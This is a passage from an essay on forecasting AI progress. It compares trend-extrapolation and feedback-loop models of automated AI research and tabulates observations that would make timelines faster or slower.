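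Extending the recent trend and modelling the feedback loop can give similar near-term forecasts. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the settings. Their model of the feedback loop, restricted to cases that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. Both forecasts rely on METR's assessment being roughly right, so if it isn't, both are probably wrong. The choice of approach matters much more after that date, because progress in the feedback loop may not continue at the same pace, as the straight line assumes it will.

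The missile example suggests that it's reasonable to depart from the trend because of a mechanism when its parts have measured rates of their own, and by about as much as those measurements support. Automated research partly meets this condition, because people have begun to measure how much AI contributes, though with wide uncertainty. Brain-like learning doesn't yet meet it, because there is no measured progress. It belongs in the third part of the forecast, where its probability and the size of its effect are both guesses.

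### Observations that should change a forecast

Forecasters learn more from new evidence if they decide beforehand how much it should change their estimates. Greenblatt did this in a 2026 piece for Redwood Research. He thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as productive, and Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6. Greenblatt also said that if he came to believe in a fourfold gain, his median estimate for the arrival of a fully automated programmer would drop from four years away to about 1.3. He calculated that such a gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is almost exactly what Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's assessment.

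The observations below would bear on the main uncertainties about algorithms.

| Observation | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory keeps accelerating for a year with the same staff and chips | Faster | Improvements would be sustaining further improvements |
| A reviewer confirms a tenfold gain over a tuned baseline at 1e25 FLOP | Faster | A gain nobody had demonstrated would now be in hand |
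| A new kind of learning algorithm beats transformers on small models, and its lead grows with size | Faster | The transformer's advantage grew in the same way |
| Other companies' capability scores steepen as Anthropic's did | Faster, if they didn't simply use more compute | The acceleration would be less likely to be one company catching up |
| Anthropic's next few models improve at the old rate of about 15 index points a year | Slower | The acceleration would look like a backlog or a one-off change |
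| Published compute figures show that larger runs explain most of the recent gains | Slower | Less of the record would be due to algorithms |
| Better AI agents still run out of ideas early in the NanoGPT race | Slower | More researchers would not mean many more discoveries |
| AI's performance on real research tasks stays far behind its benchmark scores | Slower | Benchmarks would be overstating its help with research |

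Weaker versions of these observations, such as a single model above or below a trend line, should change a forecast less. Benchmark scores may also become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Measurements of the time taken on fixed hardware or the compute needed to reach a fixed loss don't have that problem, but they cover only part of what makes a model useful.
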